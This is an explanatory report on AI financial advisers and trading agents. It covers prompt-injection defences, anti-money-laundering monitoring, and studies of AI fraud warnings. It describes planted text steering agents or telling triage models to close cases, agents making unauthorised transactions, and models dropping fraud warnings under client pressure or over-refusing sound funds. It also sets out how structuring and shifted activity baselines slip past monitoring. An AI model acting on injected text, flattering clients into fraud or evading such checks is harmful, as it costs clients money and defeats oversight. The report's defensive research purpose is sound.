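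A firm can also divide the work between two agents, so that the one reading market news and strangers' posts cannot trade. It passes only a stock's name and a proposed amount to the second agent, which makes the trades. Planted text could still distort the proposal, but it could not reach the trading agent directly.

Restricting an AI adviser's access to client data, in line with the principle of least privilege, limits what it can leak but is likely to make its advice worse. An agent that trades in one small account could manage without seeing the client's other accounts, and Robinhood could reduce the damage from a leak by hiding them. But whether an investment suits the client depends on what else she owns and when she needs the money. One compromise is to give the agent a summary, such as her total savings and the date she needs them, without account numbers or individual payments.

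### Limits the model cannot change

An attacker who plants text in the model's context may get it to ignore an instruction not to spend too much, but a spending limit in the software that handles orders applies regardless of what the model has read.

In OpenAI's tests, a policy telling models when to ask for the user's approval reduced unauthorised transactions but did not eliminate them. The tests used workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, which invited mistakes but did not necessarily include an attack. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra improved greatly on Sol, but a bank would not accept a payment limit that failed 4.3% of the time.

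*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a portfolio system from August 2026 that enforces its limits outside the model. The user sees every proposed trade, with the reasons and the tax effect, and must confirm it before it reaches the broker. Separate software then rejects any order above $5,000 by default. It also caps the share of the portfolio in one stock and stops trading after a set daily loss.

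A language model also reviews the trades, but it can only flag or cancel them. The model decides which news and prices to look up, and ordinary code applies the thresholds. For instance, if a stock has moved by 10% or more in ten days, the code cancels the trade even if the reviewer has described the move as small. Planted text in a news article could therefore make the reviewer cancel a good trade but not place a bad one. If the reviewer breaks down, trades go ahead without it, including ones it would have cancelled. No clients have used the system yet, and Pishehvar has tested it only with simulated money.

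The order limit would reject Ruth's purchase of $36,000 of a stock fund, but eight smaller orders would buy the same amount unless the limit also applies to running totals. Limits also get in the way of legitimate orders. If Ruth is worried about a crash and wants to move all $40,000 into short-term bonds, she will need eight orders or an exemption, and an attacker could exploit the exemption.

Restricting links, another remedy considered for Bunq, works similarly. The software removes any web address that isn't on the firm's list, whatever the model wrote. This also blocks harmless links to news or a fund company's website, and somebody has to maintain the list.

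### What a $2,000 account protects

The simplest way to limit losses is to give the agent a dedicated account. If Ruth gives a trading agent $2,000 and keeps her other $38,000 elsewhere, the agent's trades can cost her at most $2,000, or 5% of her savings. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the agent, as long as the account cannot borrow money or make trades that could lose more than it contains.

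But the agent also talks to Ruth, and she controls the rest. The table compares four possible results of planted text.

| What happens | Who moves the money | Ruth's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends the $2,000 on a stock that becomes worthless | The agent | $2,000 |
| She puts $38,000 in a bond fund that charges 1% a year instead of 0.1% | Ruth | About $1,030 over three years |
| She puts 90% of the $38,000 in stocks, and stocks fall 40% | Ruth | $13,680 |
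| She sends the $38,000 to a false investment website | Ruth | $38,000 |

Cutting the agent's account to $1,000 would halve the first loss but barely change the other three. In the third case, she loses almost seven times as much as the agent could have lost by itself, and a mistake by the model could cost her the same amount without any attack. An attacker could also try to get the limit raised with a false report that the agent's strategy is doing well and needs more money.

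Read-only products such as ChatGPT's finance feature carry the same risk. They remove only the first row of the table. Blocking unknown links would help against the false website, and a fixed rule comparing the share in stocks with her three-year deadline would help against the bad portfolio, as long as the rule checks advice as well as orders. Neither defence has any effect once Ruth has decided and opens her bank's app. The bank would then receive an ordinary transfer made with her own login and would have to decide whether it looked suspicious.

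## Why suspicious transactions can go unnoticed

If Ruth sends $38,000 to a false investment website, the money may well go to a money mule, someone who lets criminals move funds through his bank account. He may pass it on within hours. Her bank and his both use transaction monitoring, which checks payments and trades for signs of money laundering or fraud, but each has to find one payment among millions of similar ones. An AI adviser reads a client's records and talks to her, so it could notice things that a bank's software cannot. But operators generally build AI advisers to answer questions about money rather than to ask where it came from.

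### From a new customer to a report

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025) describes its three traditional stages. Placement brings the money into the financial system, layering obscures its source through a series of transactions, and integration is when the criminal spends or invests it as if it were legitimate. Financial advisers are most likely to meet launderers at the integration stage, when launderers look like any other client with savings to invest.

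The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes the main anti-money-laundering rules for American firms. A bank or broker must first verify its customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the firm must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who runs it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*. The firm then builds a risk profile, which suggests what payments to expect, and monitors the account.

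The monitoring software raises an alert when activity breaks a rule or doesn't fit the customer's profile. An analyst then decides whether the alert has an innocent explanation, a step called triage. Doubtful cases go to an investigator, who looks at the customer's history and the people she has paid. If the firm still suspects a crime, it must send the authorities a suspicious activity report. Investigators have traditionally written these reports by hand, which is slow and gives uneven results, according to *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025).

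These duties apply to banks, brokers, mutual funds, insurers, casinos and money transmitters, among others, but not yet to investment advisers. FinCEN adopted a rule in 2024 requiring many advisers to run anti-money-laundering programmes and file suspicious activity reports from 1 January 2026, but has since postponed the start to 1 January 2028. Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes Two‑Year Delay Of The Investment Adviser AML Rule* reports that FinCEN still intends to revise the rule before then, so its scope may change.

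An adviser's clients usually keep their money at a bank or broker that does have these duties, which narrows the gap. But the bank or broker may not know what a client told her adviser. A company that only runs a general chatbot isn't in any of these categories, even if the chatbot reads its users' bank accounts.

In an April 2026 proposal, FinCEN acknowledged that firms cannot detect and report all potentially illicit transactions, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

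### What a human adviser can notice

A human adviser can notice warning signs that don't appear in a client's transaction records. Suppose a hairdresser who earns $38,000 a year asks an adviser to invest $95,000. He needs to ask about her income and savings anyway to judge what would suit her, and the amount seems large for her income. She might have inherited the money, and if so, she can probably show him a letter from a lawyer. If her story changes, or a man she has brought along answers every question for her, the adviser can call his firm's compliance team.

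An AI adviser could ask the same question. A current model would probably notice the mismatch if it had both figures in its context and had been instructed to look for it. But it would not know about the man beside her, and she might find it easier to lie to a chat window. Human advisers are imperfect safeguards too, because one who earns a percentage of what his clients invest has a reason not to ask.

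Checking a client's answer is also getting harder for everyone. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) reports that 99.9% of companies are now exempt from a US requirement to report their owners. As a result, advisers have less information about clients who invest through a company.

### Ten deposits of $9,500

Suppose the hairdresser's $95,000 began as cash, and she made ten deposits of $9,500 at three banks over ten weeks. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious, and they add together a customer's cash deposits on the same day. She never deposited more than $9,500 in a day, so no bank filed such a report.

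| Who has the records | Deposits | Total | Duty to report suspicions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 4 | $38,000 | Yes |
| Bank B | 3 | $28,500 | Yes |
| Bank C | 3 | $28,500 | Yes |
| General chatbot linked to all three accounts | 10 | $95,000 | No |

Splitting cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold is itself a crime, known as structuring, and banks look for it. They must also report suspicious activity above $2,000 or $5,000, depending on the circumstances, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

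When someone splits ten deposits of just under $10,000 among three banks, each bank has only three or four deposits to judge by. A market trader who banks her takings every few weeks could produce the same record. If each bank's software raised an alert after five such deposits within three months, none of the three banks would get one, but a single bank receiving all ten would get one at the fifth. US banks are allowed to share information about suspected laundering, but sharing is voluntary, and one of them usually has to suspect something first.

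Only the chatbot has access to records of all ten $9,500 deposits, and unlike the other parties, it has no duty to report them. It may still miss the pattern. If the client asks where to invest $95,000, the surrounding software may fetch only her balances. Monthly totals would also hide the pattern, because ten deposits of $9,500 and five of $19,000 add up to the same amount. Some bank feeds may also not identify a deposit as cash.

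A deliberate launderer also has little reason to link all three accounts to a chatbot. The chatbot's ability to see several accounts together would be more useful for people who don't realise they are helping to launder money, such as a mule who believes he has found a job processing payments.

The reporting thresholds may soon change. A Senate bill would raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000 and the thresholds for suspicious activity reports to $3,000 and $10,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). With a $30,000 threshold, the hairdresser could deposit her $95,000 in four parts and avoid the cash report. FinCEN's director said in July that officials might raise the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September the Treasury secretary said that how long a customer has been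 with her bank might also count (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

Some reporting thresholds have fallen. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes an order requiring currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000. A model that learned the $10,000 threshold in training would apply the wrong limit there, so an operator should keep such figures in software that staff can update.

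### One client without the network

Money laundering is often visible only in the links between accounts. In a pattern called scatter-gather, one account pays ten others, and all ten send the money on to a single account. Each of the ten middle accounts receives one payment and makes one, much like the account of someone who receives wages and pays rent. An AI adviser that sees only one of these accounts can't compare it with the others, so it can miss the pattern.

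A bank can do better because it has records for all its customers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the Singaporean bank OCBC uses to count, among other things, how many of a customer's contacts already appear in suspicious transaction reports. But if the ten accounts are at ten banks, each bank has records for only one of them. Zhang and colleagues, who work at OCBC, chose not to rely on tracing whole chains of payments, partly because a single institution often can't get the data.

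An AI adviser with access to other clients' records might reveal one client's affairs to another, either by accident or because someone planted text to make it do so. This risk outweighs the benefit of letting the adviser look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Monitoring software is better suited to that task because it does not communicate with clients.

### Records cut to fit the context

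The software that selects records for the model's context may keep only the largest or most recent transactions. This works well for questions about spending but poorly for detecting laundering, because the payments that reveal it may be small or old.

In *RiskTagger*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an agent that made this kind of selection and used it to trace the roughly $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. For each account, the software ranked transactions by value and recency and passed only a limited number to the model, Qwen3-Max. Two of the researchers then assessed 113 accounts and agreed with the model's risk rating on 84.1% of them.

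In most of the disagreements, the model rated the risk lower than the experts did. It rated seven of the 17 accounts that the experts considered high-risk as only medium. It also cleared five accounts that had dealt directly with accounts known to belong to the thieves. All five had made tiny or zero-value transfers, which a ranking by value would put last. Lin and colleagues don't say that the selection caused these errors, and the model may instead have given small transfers little weight.

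An agent can also lose evidence it has already found. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 24 real cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025. Each agent started with a few known transfers, searched the records for related ones and submitted a list of those it judged relevant. When an agent's input reached 200,000 tokens, software compressed the investigation history to make room.

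The Bybit case has almost 200,000 relevant transfers. GPT-5.6 Sol came across about 4,400 of them on average but submitted only about 200, while GPT-6 Astra came across about 3,900 and submitted about 2,000. Compression may partly explain why the agents left out transfers they had found, though Fu and colleagues did not test this separately. They suggest keeping a permanent record of evidence outside the context, so that a transfer found early is still available when the agent writes its list.

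An AI adviser could use a simpler form of the same remedy. Ordinary code can count cash deposits just under $10,000 across a client's whole history and put the result, such as "ten in ten weeks", into the model's context. The result takes up only a few tokens however long the history is, but this method only finds patterns that somebody has thought to count.

### No route to the compliance team

Clients sometimes say things that are better evidence of money laundering than any payment record. A money mule might type, "My new employer sends money to my account and I forward it, so should I save some for tax?" A human adviser who heard this could tell the compliance team. An AI adviser can write a warning, but it can alert the compliance team only if its operator has given it a tool for referrals. Otherwise, the message stays in a log that the staff responsible for detecting laundering may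 never read.

A bank can add such a tool to its own assistant fairly easily. With an outside chatbot, however, one company holds the conversation and another processes the payments. A customer might tell the chatbot why a transfer is unusual, and a minute later the bank would receive a transfer that looks ordinary. Sending such conversations to banks would give them this information, but many people would be unwilling to discuss their debts with a chatbot that might report them.

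US law forbids a firm from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. A model may repeat anything in its context, so an AI adviser should be able to send referrals to the compliance team but never read the team's files.

### Agents that change what looks normal

Monitoring software often looks for sudden changes. OCBC's system, for example, compares a customer's activity over the last seven days with their activity over the last 180. Suppose a broker divides the number of orders in the last week by the weekly average over the last 180 days. If Ruth usually places one order a week and a thief adds ten in one week, the ratio rises from 1 to about 8, and the broker would probably investigate.

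Now suppose she uses an agent that places 50 orders a week. The ratio rises to about 17 in the first week, which triggers a false alarm. Six months later, 50 orders a week is normal for her account. If planted text then leads the agent to place ten extra orders, the ratio is only about 1.2, so they go unnoticed, although they would have stood out before she used the agent.

Agents could also look suspicious as a group. If thousands of customers' agents run the same strategy on the same model, they may buy the same stock within seconds of each other, as a group of manipulators would. A rule strict enough to catch the manipulators would also flag the customers.

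So far, these are predictions based on how the software works, and the effect is probably small while only about 0.7% of Robinhood's customers have agentic accounts. A separate account for the agent also helps here, because the broker can compare the agent's trades with its earlier ones and keep a record of Ruth's activity that doesn't include the agent's. A separate account doesn't help a bank that cannot tell whether an agent or a person logged in.

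### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring software has the same problem with rare events as guard models do, so most of its alerts are false. Take one million transactions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are suspicious. Software that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others produces 900 true alerts and 49,950 false ones. Its precision is

$$\frac{900}{900+49{,}950}\approx 1.8\%$$

At ten minutes per alert, analysts would need almost 8,500 hours, or more than 1,000 working days, to review them all. The software would still have missed 100 suspicious transactions.

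Detecting more suspicious transactions barely improves precision, the share of alerts that are correct. If the software caught all 1,000, precision would rise only to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect, but the firm would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09% to make half the alerts correct.

The same arithmetic applies to referrals from an AI adviser. If it wrongly referred 1% of a million conversations, the compliance team would receive 10,000 useless referrals, and a hurried analyst might close the one about the mule along with the rest. A firm should therefore reserve referrals for specific statements, such as a client saying that she forwards money for someone else, and not for a general impression that something is odd.

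### Tests on invented transactions

Banks can rarely share customers' records, so many researchers test language models on synthetic data. They know exactly which transactions in this data are laundering because a program put them there.

Pirmorad (2025), in *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection*, asked GPT-4o to reason about networks of payments. For each transaction, software collected the accounts around it and described them in text. The prompt also included eight examples of laundering patterns and four of innocent activity. Pirmorad used 2,000 transactions, half of them laundering, from a synthetic IBM dataset.

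In Pirmorad's test, GPT-4o correctly classified 63.7% of transactions as laundering or legitimate, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It detected 67.7% of the laundering transactions, and 62.7% of the transactions it flagged were laundering. It did best on simple patterns, such as one account paying many others, and was close to chance on complicated ones. Pirmorad tested no other method for comparison and presented the work as exploratory.

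GPT-4o's precision of 62.7% depends on half the transactions being laundering. The results imply that it flagged about 40% of the innocent ones. In the example with a million transactions, it would produce 677 true alerts and about 402,000 false ones, a precision below 0.2%. Pirmorad suggests using a cheaper classifier first and sending only borderline cases to the language model, which would also lower the cost. If GPT-4o instead reviewed all 50,850 alerts from the example and made errors at the same rates, precision would rise from 1.8% to about 3%, but the model would discard 291 of the 900 true alerts.

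*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to assess anti-money-laundering alerts that other software has already raised. The system retrieves the customer's profile, the transactions, the relevant policies and similar past cases, and the model must cite one of these items for each claim it makes. A separate program rejects answers that cite items that don't exist or get amounts wrong.

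The system then runs counterfactual checks, changing a fact to test whether the answer changes as it should. If the model recommends escalating an alert because of a payment to a high-risk company, the system can remove the payment and ask again. If the model gives the same answer for the same reason, it was not using the evidence it cited.

| Method | Escalated alerts that were suspicious | Suspicious alerts escalated |
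|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% |
| Decision trees on account statistics | 42% | 66% |
| Neural network on the payment graph | 46% | 71% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% |

For every 100 suspicious alerts, the rules would send investigators about 433 alerts, including 78 of the suspicious ones. The full system would send about 142, including 75 of the suspicious ones. It would miss three more suspicious alerts than the rules, but investigators would have only about a third as many alerts to review. The language model alone did worse than either conventional machine-learning method, so most of the benefit came from the evidence and the checks.

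The model's written reasons also improved. The rate of wrong numbers fell from 11% for the model alone to 3% with the full system, and the rate of invented policies fell from 14% to 2%. The share of citations that referred to evidence that existed rose from 62% to 98%. When the researchers removed a key piece of evidence, the full system adjusted properly 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the model alone. So in almost a quarter of cases, an investigator would still read a reason that had not determined the recommendation.

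Torres and colleagues don't name the language models, and they give no margins of error, so the lead over the neural network could be partly chance. They based their main test on 20,000 synthetic alerts modelled on a Danish bank's records and wrote the policy documents themselves, so a real bank's files would be messier.

### Results from real cases

The strongest evidence from a working bank is for a system where the language model makes no decisions. At OCBC, a conventional classifier called LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scores customers on 280 features, including payments over the last 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Another program lists the features that contributed most to each score. The language model only turns this list into a short explanation for the analyst.

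In the system's first month of use, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules, and alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That implies about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129. Zhang and colleagues trained the system on accounts that the police had seized or analysts had already judged, so it may be worse at detecting mules who behave in new ways.

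The bank achieved this precision by investigating only the most suspicious cases. The classifier scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100. In a test on past cases, about one in five known mules scored too low for an alert. That figure excludes mules who were never investigated, so the true share of misses could be much higher.

OCBC's analysts said the explanations helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible, but the explanations weren't always accurate. Evaluators gave GPT-OSS-120B, the best of three models, 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy on 20 confirmed cases. Common errors across the models included exaggerating how much a feature had contributed, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misunderstanding the ratio of incoming to outgoing money.

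In the cryptocurrency cases, by contrast, language models ran the investigations. On average across the 24 cases, 81% of the transfers that GPT-6 Astra submitted were relevant, and it found 60% of all relevant transfers. That is impressive for a task investigators still do largely by hand. But in each of the three largest cases, it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers because it stopped after examining a tiny part of the network.

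The rarity of relevant transfers caused problems here too. In the Bitpoint case, they made up only 0.7% of the transfers on record. Astra found 94% of them, but more than nine in ten of the transfers it submitted were irrelevant. Relevant transfers were far more common in most of the other cases, because the researchers had collected the records around a known theft or fraud. A bank's monitoring software has no such starting point, so these results are better evidence of how well models can follow stolen money than of how well they would notice that something was wrong.

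### Where language models help investigators

Language models seem most useful once there is a reason to investigate. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that draft suspicious activity reports, with one agent checking the drafts as they are written. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) uses an agent to search for news linking a customer to crime. Keyword searches produce many false matches, but a model that reads the articles may be able to tell whether "Smith convicted of fraud" refers to the customer or to someone else with the same name.

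In both uses, an investigator can check the result against its sources before acting on it. For example, she can look up a payment to check the amount given in a draft. A model's decision to dismiss an alert is much harder to check, because nobody has a reason to look at a closed alert again. A firm that lets a model dismiss alerts should therefore have people review a random sample of the dismissed ones.

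Suspects also write some of the text that a model reads during triage, such as payment descriptions and answers to a bank's questions. A launderer could plant a false explanation in this text, or an instruction to close the case. Attacks on FinVault's compliance workflows succeeded about 30% of the time. A firm can reduce this risk by letting the model add alerts to an investigator's queue but not remove any.

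## Whether AI advisers warn clients about fraudulent investments

Investment fraud is easiest to stop before the client pays. Suppose a stranger offers Ruth a private fund that has never had a losing month, and she describes it to her AI adviser before investing her $38,000. The warning signs are in her question, so the adviser doesn't need to find a pattern in payment records. It has to tell her that the fund is probably a fraud, and maintain that if she argues.

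AI advisers might not warn clients about fraudulent investments because language models can be sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong. This can happen because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A client who is already keen on a fraudulent scheme might therefore get a weaker warning than someone who asks about it neutrally, even though the keen client needs the warning more.

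### A test with twelve investments

In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether language models give weaker fraud warnings to clients who are keen to invest. He predicted that they would, and he preregistered the experiment by recording his predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. He asked seven models for their opinions on twelve investments: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3.

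| Type | Investments |
|---|---|
| Sound | An S&P 500 fund, a US government bond fund, a global stock fund |
| Risky but legitimate | An unregulated lending platform, a property trust with heavy borrowing, a high-yield bond fund |
| Fraudulent, with impossible returns | A fund earning 40% a year with almost no volatility, a cryptocurrency bot earning 15% a month |
| Fraudulent in structure | Plots of land without planning permission, an offshore binary options platform |
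| Fraudulent, with an implausible record | A fund that earned 12% a year for nine years, including 2008, and a currency account averaging 18% a year |

Arithmetic is enough to expose some of these schemes. At 15% a month, $10,000 would grow to about $53,500 in one year and $286,000 in two. The binary options platform takes bets on whether a price will rise or fall within minutes, and a winning bet earns at most 85% of the stake. If a losing bet forfeits the whole stake and the odds are even, a client loses an average of at least $7.50 on every $100 she bets. The last two schemes are harder to judge because no single detail proves fraud. Powdthavee required only that the adviser warn the client clearly and not endorse the investment.

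Each conversation had up to three messages from the client. In half, she began by asking for an honest assessment, and in the other half she said she was already fairly keen. Either way, her second message applied pressure, for example by mentioning a friend who had done well from something similar, and her third pushed again. There were 20 conversations for each combination of model, investment and opening, or 3,360 in total. GPT-4o scored the warning in each reply from 0 to 5, where 3 was a clear warning and 5 an unambiguous statement that the investment was a fraud.

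Powdthavee also recruited 1,201 US adults, gave each of them one of the investments and asked them to act as the adviser.

| Investments | Models that endorsed at first consultation | People who endorsed at first consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Risky but legitimate | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Fraudulent | 0% | 13.3% when the client was neutral, 14.1% when she was keen |

Contrary to prediction, the models' warnings about fraudulent investments hardly depended on the client's enthusiasm, averaging 4.57 for neutral clients and 4.64 for keen ones. People's endorsements hardly depended on it either, so people's main problem was failing to recognise the fraud.

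### What happened under pressure

Only nine of 3,350 later replies (0.27%) endorsed a fraudulent investment that the model had first declined to endorse. Models more often stopped warning the client without endorsing the scheme, but they did so in at most 7.9% of conversations for any combination of fraud type and opening. By comparison, 15.7% to 25.5% of the human participants reported that they had stopped warning the client. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the participants reported their own behavior while GPT-4o graded the models' replies. When GPT-4o graded what people had written to keen clients, the figures were 4.1% to 12.3%, after Powdthavee had excluded many replies that contained no usable advice.

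GPT-4o mini has a serious weakness that the averages do not show. Its warnings weakened by 2.33 points after the client's second message, compared with 0.79 for Llama and 0.52 for GPT-4o, while those from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. In one conversation about the fund that had earned 12% every year, GPT-4o mini dropped its warning completely and gave the client a checklist for going ahead.

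Models strengthened their warnings when the client's third message asked for a specific reason not to invest, and weakened them when it asked what it would take for the models to support her decision. Ruth would therefore do better to ask for the case against a scheme than for approval.

Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the obvious frauds but gave weaker warnings about the two with implausible records. Its warnings about the risky but legitimate investments averaged 1.93, compared with 3.60 for Claude. The warnings were already weak before the client applied any pressure, so training the model to resist pressure would not fix the problem.

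### Reluctance to endorse sound investments

An adviser that rejected everything would never endorse a fraud, so the 44.1% endorsement rate for sound investments matters too. Part of the gap between models and people comes from the scoring, which did not count a reply as an endorsement if it told the client to consult a professional before investing. The models almost never warned clients about the sound funds.

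Declining to endorse a sound fund can also be good advice. The client had said nothing about her age, debts or deadline, and an S&P 500 fund would be a poor choice for money that Ruth needs in three years. A low endorsement rate also doesn't show that models are too cautious in general. *AI Financial Advice* found that the advice of general-purpose models broadly fits life-cycle theory.

Still, unnecessary caution costs clients money. Suppose clients follow whatever advice they get, a fraud takes the whole $10,000, and a client who avoids a sound fund earns 4% in a savings account instead of 10%. People's endorsements would then cost an average of about $1,370 per question about a fraud, while the models' extra reluctance would cost about $205 in the first year per question about a sound fund. Clients would lose less that year by asking the models than by asking people only if more than about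 13% of the questions concerned frauds, and this threshold rises the longer clients stay out of the market.

### How far the result carries

The people in the experiment were not licensed advisers, and nobody seems to have repeated it with professionals, who might do much better. But more than three-quarters of the participants answered at least four of five financial literacy questions correctly, and even in this group 13% to 23% stopped warning the client under pressure. Lay people are also a realistic alternative for many clients. In the US survey that Kapadia and colleagues cite, 35% of those who had sought financial guidance asked family, slightly more than the share who consulted a professional, and 23% asked friends.

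The evidence that no model endorsed a fraud is weaker than the evidence that the models warned clients. Powdthavee used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade 250 replies first graded by GPT-4o. The two graders agreed every time on whether a reply contained a warning, but GPT-4o counted eight endorsements and Claude counted 50. Only 22 of the replies concerned sound investments, so at least 28 of Claude's endorsements were for risky or fraudulent ones. The sample deliberately included many borderline replies, so it cannot be used to estimate the overall rate of endorsement. But a stricter grader might well have found some endorsements of fraud where GPT-4o found none.

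The questions also made fraud easier to detect than it would often be in practice. Every opening message asked whether the investment was legitimate, what the red flags were and whether the adviser would recommend it, whereas a keen client might only ask which account to take the money from. The descriptions also mentioned details such as a missing registration or an undisclosed strategy, which such a client may not know or may leave out.

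The models received no account data and no planted text meant to mislead them. Fraudsters can influence the text a model reads as well as what the client believes. *An AI investment scam journey*, from the Australian government's consumer finance site Moneysmart, warns that fraudsters create false information designed to appear in AI-generated answers.

An operator's instructions can weaken warnings too. The main experiment used none, so Powdthavee repeated the first consultation with four of the models under different instructions. When he told them to be encouraging and match the client's enthusiasm, their warnings fell by 0.24 points for neutral clients and 0.44 for keen ones, although every reply still contained a warning. Telling them to protect clients from financial harm and flag signs of fraud produced the strongest warnings. A company that tells its AI adviser to be friendly therefore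 has to check that this hasn't weakened its warnings about fraud.

### Newer models and stored preferences

Powdthavee tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the test does not seem to have been repeated with current ones. Related tests suggest that more capable models are better at delivering bad news. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) asked 18 models for advice in nine areas, including finance. In 130 of the requests, a fact such as an eligibility deadline made the obvious answer wrong. The researchers checked whether enough useful advice remained once they ignored the purely supportive sentences. Depending on the model, 0% to 37.7% of replies had too little, and the rate was generally much lower in stronger models.

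Stored information about a client may be a bigger problem than the client arguing with the model. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correctly answered questions about companies' financial documents. In some runs, the user rejected the model's answer or proposed a wrong one. In others, the model received invented facts about the user's beliefs and preferences, written to conflict with the correct answer.

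| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 87% | 89% | 83% |
| User says the answer is wrong | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| User proposes a wrong answer | 87% | 69% | 71% |
| User's preferences in the prompt | 49% | 55% | 24% |
| User's preferences retrieved by a tool | 79% | 73% | 39% |

GPT-5.2 kept its answers when a user argued with it, but its accuracy fell by 38 percentage points when the prompt contained the user's preferences. The three models acknowledged the influence of these preferences in only 26% to 49% of their answers, so clients would often have no sign that their views had shaped the reply.

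These preferences were deliberately misleading, and the questions did not involve fraud. A milder test produced a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a claim that the user might make. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone other than the user had little effect. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it.

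Pressure can also make models too trusting. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could tell truthful statements from deceptive ones. False pressure from the user reduced accuracy in all six, by an average of 6.3 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 recognised 73% of the deceptive statements at first but only 55% under pressure. Models may have resisted pressure more easily in Powdthavee's study because the evidence of fraud was so clear.

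An AI adviser can check whether a fund is fraudulent without using a client's self-described risk tolerance, although it needs her goals and deadline to judge whether an investment suits her. An operator could therefore run the fraud check in a separate model call that leaves out her profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest omitting profiles when a task calls for factual correction. Removing preferences from a prompt that already contains them works less well. When Zhao and colleagues used another model to filter them out, GPT-5.2's accuracy recovered from 49% to only 67%.

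### A described scheme and a payment record

An OpenAI investigator told News 5 Cleveland that about 25 million people a week ask ChatGPT whether a message is a scam, and that it reliably identifies scams in the company's tests (*25 million people are asking ChatGPT this question every week*). Older models often misclassified real messages. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani et al., 2026) tested nine models, mostly from 2024, on sorting 2,742 messages into scam, clean and uncertain. The best model got about 65% right, while calling every message a scam would have scored 47%. The researchers had labelled 29% of the messages uncertain because nobody could classify them without further information, such as the sender's address.

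A payment record gives a model less evidence of fraud than a sales pitch does. A pitch such as "Guaranteed 15% a month, not registered with any regulator" closely resembles the fraud warnings in a model's training data, but a record such as "Transfer, $38,000, Northgate Capital" omits the promised returns and would look the same if the client were paying an honest fund company. Recognizing such a transfer as suspicious usually requires comparing it with the client's earlier payments or with other customers' payments to the same account, as transaction monitoring does. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) found that language models asked to classify raw transactions missed patterns of fraud and did far worse than conventional methods designed for tables. The models improved when given a few informative details and similar past cases.

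Investment fraud is especially hard to detect in transaction records because the victim makes the payment herself. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) points out that her login details, device and timing all look legitimate to the bank. An AI adviser with access to her account can ask her what the payment is for. If she answers honestly, it can judge the scheme from her description, which models do much better than detecting fraud from records. But the operator has to build the adviser to ask, and questions about every new payee would soon annoy her.

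When a client asks an AI adviser about an investment matters as much as what it answers. Deccan Herald's *ChatGPT Helps Bengaluru Retiree Avoid Further Cyber Scam Losses* reports that a 77-year-old man in India used ChatGPT to look into a supposed wealth manager and found many complaints about the organisation. By then he had lost 6.71 million rupees, roughly $75,000, and he had become suspicious only when the fraudsters refused to pay out his profits. His first payment was 500,000 rupees, so asking ChatGPT at that point might have saved him more than 90% of the money.

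## Who owes the client a duty and who bears the loss

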